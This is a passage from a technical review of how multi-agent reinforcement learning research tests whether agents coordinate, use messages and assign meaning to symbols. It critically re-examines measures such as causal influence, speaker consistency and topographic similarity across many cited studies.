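| Chasers | 1.85 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Springs | 4.29 | Strong |
| Trained | 13.70 | Barely more than for Chasers |

Barton and colleagues describe the trained predators' reward as roughly ten times higher, but by their figures it is about 7.4 times the Chasers' and 3.2 times the Springs'. They also call these figures log-scaled, in which case these would not be ratios of the rewards themselves. The ranking is the same either way. The trained predators scored by far the highest but showed almost no sign of responding to each other, so a high team score does not guarantee collaboration.

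The trained predators may still have coordinated. They had never encountered a teammate that moved like a pendulum, and they may have learned to respond only to teammates that chase the prey. The test games also lasted 2,000 steps, compared with 25 in training. The predators might have had fixed roles, like Grupen and colleagues' pursuers that could not observe each other, and this test would not detect that.

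*Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018) proposes using convergent cross mapping as a training objective. As with the influence reward, a high score would then be weaker evidence that coordination had emerged, because the agents would have been trained directly for it.

### Recent measures of teamwork

Researchers have repeatedly found that high scores don't always reflect teamwork. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) reports that agents built to work with unfamiliar partners often earn high rewards without meaningful coordination. Adding a reward for helpful dependence between partners increased that dependence but left task performance unchanged. *Coordination Matters* (2026) recommends measuring how often agents get in each other's way, whether they complete joint tasks, how they divide the work and how much effort they waste. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) searches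 a recording for cases where one agent helps another, then checks whether the task could have been completed without that help.

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes each agent's estimate of the future reward from its best action in a given situation and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. If three agents that share a reward expect 10, 10 and 4, the total is 12. A large total marks a situation where the agents may fail to coordinate, but a small one doesn't show that any agent is responding to another.

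The most thorough of these tests is in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026). Two predators hunted two prey on a small grid, and either predator could make a capture alone. The main measure compares a pair's captures with the number predicted from its members' separate abilities. Suppose two random predators make one capture per 100 steps. Replacing one of them with predator A raises this to three, and replacing one with predator B instead raises it to four. A adds two captures and B adds three, so the prediction for the pair is six (1 + 2 + 3), and they must make more than that to show any gain from hunting together.

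On the 5-by-5 grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators did in 20 of 24 combinations of training method and conditions. But the pair outperformed its individual members in only two of the 24, and both gains disappeared when the predators always took the action they rated best. Atif and colleagues note that two predators each chasing the nearest prey would produce the same pattern, though an observer would probably call the joint captures pack hunting.

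They also measured how much one predator's move revealed about the other's in the same situation. This measure rose whenever both reacted to the same thing, even if neither responded to the other. On a larger, 8-by-8 grid, the predators had never tried most of the actions they rated best, so they often had to choose between equally rated actions. One version of the program broke these ties by taking the first action on the list, a move to the right. In all 12 comparisons, these predators' moves depended on each other more than those of predators that broke ties at random, yet they never met the standard for coordination. The common cause here was a default setting in the code, which an observer could not have found by watching the prey.

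## Testing whether messages are used

Influence is easier to test when agents have a separate channel for messages, because researchers can change what one agent sends without moving anything in the environment. But even with a channel, an agent may send symbols that closely match what it does next while the receiving agent ignores them all.

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues trained agents that behaved almost exactly like this. By the measures most researchers used at the time, the agents appeared to communicate.

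### A game with free messages

Two agents play a matrix game. Each picks one of two, four or eight actions, and each has a payoff table that gives its reward for every combination of actions. Both agents see both tables. Before they act, a randomly chosen agent sends a symbol, and the other sends one back. Messages do not directly affect the rewards. The agents have 4, 6 or 10 symbols, slightly more than the number of actions, so each action could have its own symbol.

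When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In games where their interests overlapped, each settled on a single action. This makes sense, because an agent that always faces the same payoffs can learn its opponent's habits without messages. Lowe and colleagues therefore redrew every payoff each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. This made the other agent's next action much harder to predict from its past actions, so a message about it could be useful.

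They then divided communication into two parts. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if there is some message m for which

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here π(o, m) is the listener's policy when it observes o and receives m, 0 is an empty message, and the bars measure the distance between the two policies. Lowe and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found only one measure designed to detect listening.

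That measure and two others all use mutual information:

Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of an action a and a message m, and is zero when the two are independent. The action a is the sender's own next action in speaker consistency, and the other agent's next action in instantaneous coordination, the existing measure of listening. Jaques and colleagues had used both measures, which rely on counting how often messages and actions occur together over many games.

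Lowe and colleagues proposed a third measure, the causal influence of communication, which applies the formula within one game at a time. Researchers give the listener each possible message in turn, holding its observation o fixed, and read the action probabilities π(a | o, m) from its network. They set p(a, m) equal to π(a | o, m) p(m), calculate the sum, and average the results over many games. Like Jaques and colleagues' measure of influence through movement, this measure requires access to the listener's policy and rules out a shared cause.

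### A truthful sender

The three measures can give quite different answers for the same pair of agents. Suppose a sender chooses between actions 1 and 2 by tossing a coin and truthfully announces its choice. In half the games, the listener's best reply is to match the sender's action, and in the other half it is to choose the opposite one. The listener can see which kind of game it is in and always gives the best reply. Over 1,000 games, the expected counts are:

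| Best reply | Sender announces 1 | Sender announces 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Listener plays 1 (250 games) | Listener plays 2 (250 games) |
| Mismatch | Listener plays 2 (250 games) | Listener plays 1 (250 games) |

The message determines the sender's action, so speaker consistency is 1 bit. After either message, the listener plays action 1 in 250 games and action 2 in the other 250, so instantaneous coordination is 0. Yet in every game, changing the message would change the listener's action. With both messages equally likely, the causal influence within each game is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions.

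Instantaneous coordination can also be too high. Both agents in Lowe and colleagues' experiment see the payoff tables, and tables that lead the sender to send X may also tend to make action 1 better for the listener. The score would then be positive even if the listener ignored the message. Similarly, two predators following the same prey can seem to follow each other. In summarizing the measures, Lowe and colleagues treat a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening, which seems too generous for a game like theirs.

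Causal influence also has a weakness, because it depends on the choice of p(m), the weight given to each message. The published procedure weights each message by how likely the sender is to send it in that game. If the sender is certain to send X, X gets all the weight and the influence is 0, even if the listener would have acted differently after Y. Weighting all messages equally avoids this, but the result then includes messages that the sender might never send.

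### Consistent messages with almost no effect

After training with changing payoffs, the agents showed the usual signs of communication. In games with two actions, speaker consistency was 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random symbols. These figures use natural logarithms, so the maximum for two equally likely actions is about 0.69. Lowe and colleagues inspected one pair and found that one agent clearly signalled its next action.

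Two other common measures pointed the same way. Context independence, which rewards a one-to-one match between symbols and concepts, is

(1/|C|) Σ p(m_c | c) p(c | m_c)

where C is a set of concepts, such as colours, and m_c is the symbol that most strongly indicates concept c. It was 0.408 for the trained agents and 0.137 for random symbols. The entropy of the messages, which measures how unpredictable they are, was lower for the trained agents, as one would expect if they used symbols consistently. However, an agent that sends the same symbol in every game also has low entropy, and its messages carry no information.

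There was also a plausible reason for signalling to emerge, since the agents' interests partly overlapped, each was uncertain about the other's next action, and announcing their actions could help both. To test this explanation, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents under three changed conditions and measured speaker consistency again.

| How the agents trained | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
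|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| With random symbols in place of the real messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| With no training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| With separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second condition, each agent produced a message, but both agents saw a random symbol instead. No message could affect anything throughout training, yet the messages predicted their senders' actions as well as before. The difference between 0.202 and 0.198 is far smaller than the standard error of about 0.04. An effect on the listener therefore cannot explain why consistency developed, so these messages were at most cues, not signals.

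The third condition strongly suggests the cause. A message output left at its original random weights produced nearly as much consistency in the smallest games and more in the largest. Lowe and colleagues' agents used the same hidden layers for both outputs. For an agent to choose well, the last of these layers has to separate games that call for different actions. The message output takes its input from the same layer, so its symbols tend to divide the games along similar lines, whatever its weights are.

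Suppose, for example, that one unit in that layer is +1 before action 1 and −1 before action 2. The message output has two symbols, X and Y, and its random, untrained weights from this unit are 0.7 for X and −0.3 for Y. With the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, the agent sends X about 73% of the time before action 1 and 27% before action 2. If the actions are equally common, speaker consistency is about 0.11, more than half of what the trained agents reached.

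When the two outputs had separate networks, consistency fell almost to zero in the smallest and largest games. With four actions it was still 0.124, well above the 0.008 for random symbols. Lowe and colleagues write that consistency disappeared completely, and they don't explain this exception. In another version of the experiment, where agents remembered the previous five rounds and learned by a different algorithm, consistency with separate networks was below 0.02 for every size of game, and scrambling the messages still made little difference to agents with shared layers.

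### Reading the influence scores

In games with two actions, the average causal influence was 1.408, only slightly above the 1.386 that Lowe and colleagues give as the minimum, the score when changing the message has no effect. The average therefore isn't evidence of a strong effect, even though it is much larger than the speaker consistency of 0.202. The minimums for the larger games are 1.792 and 2.303. The three minimums are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols.

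Mutual information has a minimum of zero, and so does the published procedure. The table's figures would make sense if the calculation had added the entropy of equally likely symbols, which is constant for each size of game, but the paper doesn't mention this. If so, subtracting that constant gives the influence, which is 0.022 with two actions, 0.005 with four and 0.000 with eight. The largest is only about 3% of the maximum possible with two actions, 0.69.

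Lowe and colleagues also report that influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3%, 97.9% and 99.9% of games. These percentages are not strictly comparable because the minimum differs between the three sets of games, and 2% of a higher minimum is a wider margin. Agents may have listened to some extent in roughly one in ten of the smallest games, but this had no measurable benefit, since their average reward was 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random ones.

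Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an agent's action, and removing the message from the network's input did not significantly reduce its accuracy. The agents had little reason to listen, because both could see both payoff tables, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks where one agent knows something the other needs. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this failure is common, but they suspect it could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, a standard design for such networks.

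### Removing, scrambling and swapping messages

The simplest way to test whether agents use messages is to block the messages after training and see whether the agents do worse. Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on this test. A neural network can fail when its input differs from anything it encountered in training, so replacing the messages with zeros may harm an agent that had learned nothing from them.

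A small drop may also be due to chance. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents to reach two different goals on a 6-by-6 grid while sending each other one bit per step. When the researchers replaced every message with 0, the success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6%, and they conclude from this drop that the messages are "actively used". In a version where each agent saw only part of the grid, the rate fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. The paper's tables give no error bars. If each figure came from 1,000 test games, the standard errors of the two differences would be about 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points, which are larger than the drops themselves.

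Hill and colleagues also report that one agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. In that version, both agents saw the positions of everything on the grid, so the positions could explain both the message and the move. Their silencing test was also fairly weak, because 0 was one of the two ordinary messages and many of the messages set to 0 would already have been 0.

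Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second group of agents without a channel, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. They consider a higher reward with the channel sufficient evidence that agents communicate. However, Lazaridou and Baroni's objection about extra network capacity applies here, and other things introduced along with a channel can also improve performance. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that learned to describe their surroundings in language did better at their task even when they sent no messages. Equal rewards would not show that messages go unused, because agents without a channel may do just as well by following a fixed convention.

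Scrambling the messages throughout training controls well for capacity, because it keeps the channel and removes only the information. But it produces new agents, which may have learned another way to coordinate. Scrambling the messages after training tests the original agents, but it has the opposite drawback to silence, because it gives the listener false information.

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) measured how large this difference can be in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*. Their agents were language models that write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Each agent held one of the two facts needed to answer a science question with eight options, and they exchanged short lists of numbers taken from their internal activity. The receiver answered 72.6% of questions correctly with no messages, 80.8% with the right messages, and 46.8% with messages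 produced for a different question.

The 34-point gap between right and wrong messages is strong evidence that the receiver used their content. But the gap would greatly overstate how much the messages helped, because having them was only 8.2 points better than silence. Gazzaev and colleagues trained the channel with direct supervision, so they do not claim that the communication was emergent.

In a simpler task, they replaced a fact that the sender held without changing the receiver's own information. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9%. This kind of test is more demanding than scrambling because it checks for a specific answer, not just a changed one.

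The causal influence measure is based on changing one message while keeping everything else in the situation the same. This probably gives the clearest evidence of listening, but it can still miss a lot. A listener that remembers nine messages about food to the left may ignore a tenth about food to the right. A message may also affect what the listener does much later, but the basic measure covers only the listener's next action. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages and following the listener for longer.

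Swapping symbols does not reveal every way that agents communicate. Lazaridou and Baroni cite studies in which agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending the conversation. Changing the length of such a conversation would have an effect, but changing its symbols might not.

A successful swap may also prove little. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, call positive listening a relatively weak demand, since a listener can satisfy it by reacting to the presence of a message, regardless of which one it is. They propose counting how many alternative messages would have changed the listener's behaviour. Suppose there are five symbols, and a listener turns left after symbol 2 and right after any other. When it receives symbol 2, four alternatives would change its action, but when it receives symbol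 3, only one would. They also refine positive signalling by asking whether a message depends on a particular observation or action, given everything else the sender has observed and done.

Communication requires signalling as well as listening, so Lazaridou and Baroni overstate the case when they write that high causal influence is enough to establish it. Two agents could avoid each other by both acting on a random symbol, as drivers act on a traffic light. The listener's actions would depend heavily on the message, but the message would carry no information about anything the sender had observed.

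A listener can't be using messages if every weight from the message input into its network is zero, because no message can then have any effect. But large weights don't show that the listener uses messages. In Lowe and colleagues' agents, the weights on messages were about as large as those on payoffs, even though changing a message almost never changed an action.

### Training agents to signal and listen

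Agents often fail to use a channel even when they would gain from it. If the sender's symbols are random, the listener does best to ignore them, and if the listener ignores them, the sender gains nothing by choosing them carefully. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to break this deadlock by also training the agents to signal and listen.

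For signalling, they encouraged the sender to use all its symbols overall but to be more predictable in any particular situation. The quantity behind this is

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

where x is everything the sender has observed and done, H(m) is the entropy of its messages overall, and H(m | x) is their entropy once x is known. Maximising this directly worked badly, so Eccles and colleagues set a target for the second term, usually about half its maximum.

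For listening, they trained a second version of the listener's policy to predict its actions from its history with all messages deleted. They then rewarded the listener for differences between the two:

Σ | π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′) |

Here x includes the messages, x′ leaves them out, and π̄ is the version of the policy without messages. This comparison covers all the messages the listener has received so far, which avoids part of the problem with swapping only one. It also doesn't depend on how the ordinary policy responds to an unfamiliar row of zeros.

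The first task was to add two handwritten digits. The sender saw one digit and sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener saw the other digit and had to give the total. In the second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but couldn't reach it. The other could reach it but had to search for it unless the first agent helped. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs in each condition and counted how many learned to communicate usefully.

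| Added to training | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

A Treasure Hunt pair counted as communicating if its reward was above 13, the highest that any of 50 pairs without a channel had reached. This threshold is sensible because it allows for variation between training runs and is based on success at the task rather than on the quantities that training had pushed up.

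In the digit task, Eccles and colleagues also calculated how much each agent could gain from the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. When they added the reward for listening, the sender's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed. The reward for signalling reversed the order. This fits well with their account of the deadlock, in which an agent has something to learn from once its partner starts using the channel.

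Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the sender for its influence on the listener, as Jaques and colleagues had, but none of the 50 pairs learned to add digits. They explain that the message that most influences a listener may have nothing to do with the digit the sender saw, so this reward doesn't encourage informative messages. A similar pressure was more useful in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025), where removing it slowed learning and reduced final performance in some environments.

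Finally, Eccles and colleagues tested listening directly in two Treasure Hunt pairs, the best and the median of those trained with both additions. In the median pair, one symbol meant that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. After 100 steps of each game, they overrode the channel and continuously sent the symbol most strongly linked to one tunnel. The median pair's listener reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were left alone. For the best pair, the averages were 41 and 85 steps.

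These differences are large, and the researchers had predicted the effect. However, they did not compare it with the effect of a different constant message. In the median pair, one symbol was almost equally likely for all four tunnels. If sending that symbol continuously had also brought the listener to the rightmost tunnel sooner, the effect might have come from constant messages of any kind.

### Whether newer studies test for listening

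Researchers now often use the term "positive listening" but measure it in very different ways. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives, and takes high accuracy as a sign of listening. This test has the same weakness as instantaneous coordination, because the message and the action may both depend on where the prey is.

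*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures listening as the gain in reward when communication is enabled, over five training runs. It also describes a game in which one agent found the prey at step 9 and broadcast a message, and a second agent turned towards the prey at step 10. Because the second agent was blind by design, the turn is hard to explain by something both agents saw. But this example is only one turn in one game.

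*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) measures signalling by how closely the messages follow the state of the environment, and compares agents with and without communication. Agents without communication still infer messages, but each uses only its own. This is a better test than deleting the channel because both groups keep the same components. The agents learned by imitating an expert rather than from reward, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning would produce.

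*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of the receiver with a null comparison. Pairs of agents based on commercial language models played matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one condition, the researchers instructed each agent to send its partner ten numbers of up to three digits, with no agreed meaning. In another, they inserted computer-generated random numbers and presented them in the same way.

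The agents' actions depended on the numbers that other agents had produced. In single-round games, their actions showed no dependence on the inserted numbers, and in repeated games the dependence was no greater than chance would produce. The agents were therefore not simply reacting to the presence of numbers. In a single-round game with the same payoffs and instructions in every run, the two agents share no circumstances that vary, so any dependence between one agent's numbers and the other's action has to come through the exchange.

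Buscemi and colleagues found no consistent effect on cooperation, which rose or fell depending on the game and the model. They also found the numbers hard to interpret, although the agents often reused values from the payoff table.

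## Testing what messages refer to

Even when changing a message changes what the listener does, observers can be wrong about what the message refers to. If a listener picks the picture of a dog whenever it receives symbol 14, the symbol might mean "the darker picture", though an observer would probably translate it as "dog". Both translations fit every pair in which the dog is darker.

### Pictures and random noise

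In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found agents whose symbols looked like names for objects but probably weren't. The agents played an image game that Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. A sender sees two photographs of different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet, knows which one is the target, and sends one of 100 symbols. A receiver sees the same photographs in random order and picks one. If it picks the target, both agents get a reward of 1. In a harder version, the receiver sees a different beaver and a different bayonet, which should encourage the agents to communicate about kinds of object.

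An existing image-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the agents receive instead of the image. The network had already learned to classify objects, so information about categories such as beavers and bayonets was available to the agents from the start. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that studies of this kind usually rely on a fixed network, so they can't show how communication affects the way agents see.

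To find out whether the agents kept that information, Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar the sender's internal activity was for the two pictures in every test pair. They did the same for the receiver and for the original lists of numbers, then correlated the three sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets rank all the pairs in the same order.

With identical photographs, 96 of 100 training runs succeeded. In these runs, the sender and receiver correlated at 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the original input. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while that between a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Pictures of the same kind of object became less similar on average, even though the game never requires agents to tell one dog from another and they could have learned to treat all dogs alike.

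Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random numbers. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| Training | Test on identical photographs | Test on different photographs | Test on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The noise contained no objects, so the agents cannot have been naming any. A much simpler code would work, such as one symbol for "the target has the larger number in position 17" and another for "the target has the smaller number". *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes the result as unsurprising, because agents can easily succeed by sending a short summary of low-level details.

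Bouchacourt and Baroni infer that the agents had extracted no information about kinds of object, which seems too strong given the 83% success rate when the sender and receiver saw different photographs. Two beaver photographs have little in common except what beaver pictures tend to share, so the agents must have used some feature correlated with being a beaver. They could have checked which of the two pictures they were shown had more of a feature that is usually stronger in beavers, and the same comparison would also work on noise.

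In a further test, Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise inputs was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of pairs, which they take as a sign that it compares the two inputs rather than naming the target. But a sender that named each input separately, using all 100 symbols equally often, would also give two random inputs different names 99% of the time. Keeping the target and changing the other input would be more informative, because the symbol should often change if the sender is comparing the inputs but not if it is naming the target.

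### Codes without separate words

Simple objects with known attributes make codes easier to inspect. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One bot saw an object. The other asked it two questions, receiving an answer to each, and then had to report two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape. Each question and answer was a single symbol. The bots trained on 80% of the objects and learned to describe those almost perfectly.

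When each bot had 64 symbols, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for the whole object. On new objects, the bots got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols and 12 answer symbols, to match the three attributes and their 12 values, so one symbol could have meant "colour?" and another "red". The questioning bot instead used its first symbol to identify the whole task, with X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style. The two answers together then picked out one of 16 combinations, and neither had a consistent meaning alone. An observer could still have compiled a dictionary by counting which symbols accompanied red objects, but the bots were not using the symbols as words with those meanings.

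Separate words appeared only after Kottur and colleagues reduced the answer symbols to four and erased the answering bot's memory between questions. The questioning bot now used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour. The answer 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X. These bots described 74.4% of new cases correctly. The test used only about 13 objects, but the improvement is large. It came from restrictions the designers chose after seeing the earlier codes, so they were partly responsible for the human-like structure.

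### Compositionality and new combinations

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, as in "red circle". In *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning*, Keresztury and Bruni (2020) complain that researchers often claim compositionality after just looking over the messages or labelling symbols by hand.

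The standard numerical measure is topographic similarity, which tests whether similar objects get similar messages:

topographic similarity = correlation between d(object i, object j) and d(message i, message j), over all pairs

The distance between two objects is often the number of attributes on which they differ. The distance between two messages is usually the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares rankings and has a maximum of 1.

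Suppose there are four objects, two of which are edible, and two possible codes for them:

| Object | Edible? | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Yes | pm | pm |
| Red square | No | pn | pn |
| Blue circle | No | qm | qn |
| Blue square | Yes | qn | qm |

Of the six pairs of objects, four differ only in colour or only in shape, and two differ in both. In Code A, the messages differ by one symbol for the first four pairs and by two for the others, so topographic similarity is 1. In Code B, the messages for the red circle and the blue square differ by only one symbol, although the objects differ in both colour and shape. The messages for the blue circle and the red circle differ completely, although the objects have the same shape. Code B's topographic similarity is −0.5.

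A listener that has learned Code B can identify all four objects. The code also has a simple structure, in which the first symbol gives the colour and m means "edible". If the observer describes the objects by colour and edibility instead of colour and shape, Code B scores 1 and Code A scores −0.5. Topographic similarity therefore measures how well a code fits the observer's list of attributes, and the agents may have sorted the objects differently.

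Another test is whether agents can describe new combinations, such as a blue square when they have seen only other blue things and other squares. Lazaridou and Baroni note that this test assumes a code must be compositional to handle new combinations.

*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) found this assumption false. In the paper's game, a sender described an object's attributes and a receiver had to reconstruct all of them. The sender learned by reinforcement, while the receiver learned directly from the correct answers. The researchers held out 10% of the combinations of values for testing. With two attributes of 10 values each, the agents failed completely on new combinations, but with 100 values each they often succeeded.

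The agents' accuracy on new combinations had little relation to how compositional their codes were. Chaabouni and colleagues compared this accuracy with three measures of compositionality in 141 versions of the game, and only four versions showed a significant correlation for any of the measures. In one version, codes with over 98% accuracy had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

To find out how such codes worked, the researchers shuffled the symbols in only one position across all the messages. They did this for two codes with three-symbol messages, both over 99% accurate on new combinations. The table shows how often the receiver still got each attribute right.

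| Position shuffled | Partly readable code: attribute 1 | Partly readable code: attribute 2 | Tangled code: attribute 1 | Tangled code: attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Second | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Third | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |

In the partly readable code, the receiver relies on the third symbol for attribute 1 and the second for attribute 2, and uses the first when either of these is ambiguous. In the tangled code, no position encodes a single attribute, and shuffling the symbols in any position makes the receiver worse at recovering both attributes. The tangled code handles new combinations just as well. An agent that correctly describes its first blue square may therefore have no separate symbol for "blue".

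Chaabouni and colleagues found that new receivers learned compositional codes faster, and that codes in which each position had a distinct role usually handled new combinations well. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) argue that these benefits depend on the task, because in some tasks agents learn a non-compositional code just as quickly. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) also reviews experiments in which codes with low compositionality scores generalised well.

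### Five claims about a foraging language

*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that foraging agents developed five properties of human language. The agents move around a 5-by-5 grid, observe only the 3-by-3 area around them, and send one of four symbols at each step. In the score game, each agent can learn the score of only one of two items, and both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. In the timing game, two items appear at different times while the agents wait on opposite sides. The agents must then collect the items together in the order they appeared, and they can exchange symbols only when next to each other.

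The agents in the score game can't observe each other, so they are unlikely to succeed consistently without messages. If each followed the rule "go to my item if it scores above 125, and otherwise go to the other one", with scores spread evenly up to 250, they would choose the same item only about half the time. Trained pairs succeeded in 98.7% of games.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also trained agents without messages and tested them on games where both items had high scores. Agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 40% for agents without them. Agents that could observe each other but not send messages reached 60%. This is good evidence that listeners use the messages in the score game, but it doesn't show what the messages mean. The evidence for the five properties varies in how much it involves the listener:

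| Property | What it means | Main evidence | Does the measure depend on the listener? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrariness | Symbols get their meaning by agreement | Partners succeed while using different symbols in the same situations | Success does, but the comparison of symbols does not |
| Interchangeability | Agents understand the messages they produce | Success with a copy of itself, divided by success with other agents | Yes |
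| Displacement | Messages can refer to things that are elsewhere or in the past | A classifier predicts where and when items appeared from the messages | No |
| Cultural transmission | Patterns spread between agents | Agents closer together in a ring use more similar messages and succeed more often | Success does, but similarity does not |
| Compositionality | Messages have reusable parts | Topographic similarity | No |

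Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded in just 6.5% of games when each was paired with a copy of itself. Their messages in the same situations had a similarity of 0.215, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random strings of four equally common symbols would match at about a quarter of positions, so the two agents had essentially separate codes. When three agents trained together, success with a copy rose to 94.4%.

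Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues conclude that each agent in the original pairs understood its partner's language but not its own. That is probably part of the explanation, but a copy of the agent also moves differently from the usual partner, which could also matter because both agents have to pick up the item at the same moment. Researchers could separate the two causes by letting the copy move as usual but replacing its messages with those the usual partner would have sent.

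The evidence for displacement is weaker. In the timing game, the classifier predicted when an item had appeared with better-than-chance accuracy, and the researchers compare the messages to adverbs of time. But each agent produces its messages and actions from the same memory layer, so its symbols may be informative even if the partner ignores them, as in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games.

The agents succeeded in 97.5% of these games, so they probably passed on something about timing. A message could mean "my item appeared at step 3" or "collect mine first". A classifier could predict the time from the message whichever it meant, because agents whose items appeared early would usually send "mine first". To tell the two meanings apart, researchers could keep the message fixed and change when the listener's own item appeared. A listener that understood "step 3" should collect its own item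 first if it appeared at step 2, but not if it appeared at step 5. A listener that understood "mine first" should collect the speaker's item first in both cases.

To study cultural transmission, the researchers arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each one only with its two neighbours and itself. Similarity and success declined gradually with distance around the ring, but agents still had some success with others they had never trained with. All 15 agents learned at the same time, so the experiment shows a code spreading within a group, not from one generation to the next.

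The claim of compositionality rests on topographic similarity, which was about 0.31 for three agents in the score game. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues describe the values in larger populations as high. But Chaabouni and colleagues' results show that a value in this range is little evidence of how a code works. The observers also chose the attributes used to calculate the similarity, which were the items' positions and scores.

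### Training for readable messages

Other researchers train agents to produce codes that people can read. *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (Karten, Kailas and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty when symbols in the same message carry overlapping information. The penalty encourages each symbol to carry different information, so finding that the symbols do this is weak evidence that the task alone produced the separation.

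In Bhardwaj (2025), in *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, the designer's categories are part of the reward. The speaker sees one of six shapes in red or blue and sends up to four characters, and the listener names the colour and the shape. Getting only the shape right earns 1, getting only the colour right earns 0, and getting both wrong loses reward. The agents therefore have a reason to treat colour and shape separately before they have sent a single message. Bhardwaj gives this dictionary for the finished code:

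| Colour | Vertical line | Diagonal cross | Square | Horizontal line | T shape | Upright cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | b | e | d | bb, bbb | ee, eee | be |
| Blue | c | a | f | cc, ccc | aa, aaa | ca |

Replacing b with c, e with a, and d with f turns every red message into a blue one. This pattern holds for all six shapes and is unlikely to be an accident.

Bhardwaj goes further and reads "be", the red upright cross, as a combination of the vertical line and the diagonal cross. On this reading, "ee" should mean two diagonal crosses, but it means a T. A simpler explanation is that the reward favours short messages. With six characters, only six of the 12 objects can have one-character messages, and the other six need at least two characters each. The dictionary has exactly this form, so the pairing of "b" with "e" may have no further meaning.

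The experiment had one training run, so other runs might produce different patterns. Bhardwaj could test the colour pattern by leaving the blue upright cross out of training. If the speaker then sent "ca" for it and the listener understood, the agents would have applied the pattern to something new.

### Checking a translation

A translation table usually matches each symbol with the category it accompanies most often. The observer chooses the categories, and some category will always fit best, even if none fits well. Automatic translation doesn't remove this problem. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues translate agents' messages using methods that translate between human languages without matched pairs of sentences. A system trained to produce English may produce plausible English from almost any input, so the output needs a null comparison.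 Researchers could randomly reassign the messages to different objects and check whether the translations describe the objects less accurately.

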